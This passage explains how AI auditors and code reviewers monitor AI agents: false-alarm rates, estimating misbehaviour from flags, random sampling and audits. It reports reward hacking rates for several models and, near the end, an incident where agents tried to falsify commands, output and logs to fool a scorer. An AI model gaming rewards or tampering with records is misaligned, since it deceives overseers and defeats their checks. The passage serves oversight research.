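Anthropic's staff get through roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week. At that rate, checking 680 alarms would take almost 23 weeks. It could take longer, because an alarm about a long transcript may be slower to assess than a summary.

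The result depends heavily on how common the misbehaviour is, which METR's dataset can't show because of how METR collected it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, in tests by the company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. The table applies the same auditor to 10,000 transcripts at several rates of misbehaviour, including those two.

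| Transcripts with misbehaviour | True alarms | False alarms | Cases missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 76 | 496 | 4 | 13% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 10 | 28% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 100 | 83% |
| 62.8% | 5,966 | 186 | 314 | 97% |

Gray Swan's figures come from test scenarios and may be far from the rates in everyday use. But they show that a developer can't assume an auditor's alarms will be as trustworthy with one model as they were with another. As models become better behaved, a larger share of the alarms will be false, and reviewers will have more reason to stop reading them. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that companies may also gradually remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. Such a rule may be useless, or it may cover a rare kind of misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet.

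### Estimating a rate and catching every case

Hall and Thompson found AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't consider the ones they tested a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

An estimate can allow for false alarms. If an auditor catches a share t of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of transcripts that are bad = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

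In the example with 2% misbehaviour, the auditor flags 6.8% of the transcripts. The formula gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct even though 72% of the alarms are false. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate, f. If the real rate were 6%, the auditor would flag 7.8% of the transcripts, and a developer who still assumed 5% would estimate that 3.1% were bad, about one and a half times the true share.

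It is safer to have people read some of the flagged transcripts. In a random 100 of the 680, about 28 would be real cases, so the developer could estimate that the flags contain between about 130 and 250 real cases. A random 100 of all 10,000 transcripts would contain about two bad ones, and could easily contain none or five. People therefore learn much more from reading the same number of transcripts if the auditor has flagged them first, even if nobody trusts any single flag.

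To catch more cases, the developer has to make the auditor more sensitive, and false alarms can then increase very quickly. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the more sensitive auditor catches 99% of the bad transcripts but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. It finds eight more bad transcripts than before, but it also raises 1,470 more false alarms and still misses two bad ones.

A random sample can't show that the auditor has caught everything either. At the original setting, the 9,320 transcripts without a flag include ten bad ones. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. If 2% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, or about 190 missed cases, the sample would still contain none about 13% of the time. If a single missed case could be a disaster, the developer needs safeguards that prevent the action, because neither the auditor nor the sample is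 guaranteed to catch it.

Ranking helps when reviewers can read only some of the alarms. For example, the 100 alarms that the auditor rates most serious might include 70 real cases, compared with about 28 in a random 100. However, an auditor that doesn't recognise a kind of misbehaviour will rank it low or not flag it, so reviewers also need to read some transcripts chosen at random.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* combines several of these checks. The researchers had Claude Fable draft a rubric for each kind of misbehaviour and corrected the drafts by hand. They applied the rubrics to 100 randomly chosen runs, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and revised the rubrics over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol then acted as a sceptical verifier of severe cases. These steps mostly remove false alarms. To find missed cases, the researchers relied on a comparison with a small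 set of human-labelled transcripts. This takes little work but can only reveal the kinds of miss that the set contains.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Engineers can stop reading an AI reviewer's comments if too many of them are wrong, so OpenAI designed its code reviewer to raise few false alarms. In a 2025 talk, Trębacz, one of its developers, said the reviewer checks every pull request (proposed code change) in the company's internal repositories. It also handles more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive.

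In their published evaluation, Trębacz and colleagues explain the choice with a formula for the value of showing a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct then saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. At 28%, the figure for the alarms in the earlier example, it loses about 8 minutes, so the engineer would be better off not seeing it. A comment breaks even when its chance of being correct is 37.5%.

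If the bug would waste ten hours instead of one, a comment would be worth showing even with a 5% chance of being correct. The right balance therefore depends on the code, and developers can adjust the reviewer for each project. A correct comment can also have negative value, for example when it points out a typo in a researcher's private notes.

The formula assigns a value to the reviewer's comments but doesn't count the harm from bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues accept missing somewhat more bugs because engineers tend to bypass a noisy reviewer. Suppose one reviewer finds 90 of 100 bugs but engineers read only a third of its comments, while another finds 60 and they read all of its comments. The engineers would learn of about 30 bugs from the first reviewer and 60 from the second.

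Positive reactions are only a rough measure of whether comments are correct. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour of work that it was right. A quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down can therefore be mistaken. Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. A code change is stronger evidence that a comment was useful, though engineers may sometimes make a change without checking whether it is needed.

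Neither figure shows how many bugs the reviewer misses. It leaves no comments on 64% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Trębacz says that some engineers have begun to treat a clean review as evidence that code is safe, which means they are using the reviewer's silence as a label. OpenAI says, without giving numbers, that it has seen fewer accepted changes that later need bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer prevents more errors than this reliance causes.

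The reviewer and the coding agent are versions of the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that the shared model is weakening oversight, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request differ. The comparison covers only comments the reviewer made, so it can't reveal errors that both versions overlook. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers note that because agents write tests as well as code, an agent's consistent blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

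### Random checks and reliable records

Random checks can also discourage misbehaviour, since an agent that doesn't know which runs people will read may have reason to behave well in all of them. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model of such checks by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden. In their model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance which runs the auditor will examine, and the agent's objective includes a strong enough penalty.

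The model also predicts that more frequent audits can lead the remaining violators to hide their actions more thoroughly. If a developer audits more often and finds less, misbehaviour may have fallen or may only be better hidden. The result is theoretical, and Gans and Holden haven't tested it on deployed agents.

The Hugging Face incident shows that this concern is realistic. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and at least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record. About 7% managed to falsify some commands or their output, though the falsifications that investigators saw were only small, obvious tests. Agents also edited log files in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those transcripts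 separately.
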